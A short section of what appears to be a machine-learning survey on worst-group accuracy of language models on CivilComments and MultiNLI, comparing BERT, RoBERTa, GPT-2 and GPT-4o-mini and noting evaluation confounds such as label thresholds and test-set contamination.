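### Language models

More pretraining has not clearly improved worst-group accuracy on text. On CivilComments, Yang and colleagues compared five language models trained with ERM and no attribute labels. BERT's worst-group accuracy was 65.6%. RoBERTa, which has the same design but was pretrained on far more text, scored 61.0%, and GPT-2 scored 14.7%. All five models are tiny by current standards, but new prompts also barely improved worst-group accuracy for the much larger GPT-4o-mini.

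The mismatch that affects zero-shot tests on Waterbirds also affects tests of prompted language models. A model that has not trained on MultiNLI is less likely to treat negation as a sign of contradiction. On CivilComments, a prompted model's answers may differ from the labels because it uses a different threshold for "toxic", which would lower its accuracy in some groups even if it used no shortcut. Both datasets have also been public for years, so a model's pretraining data may include the test examples and their labels.
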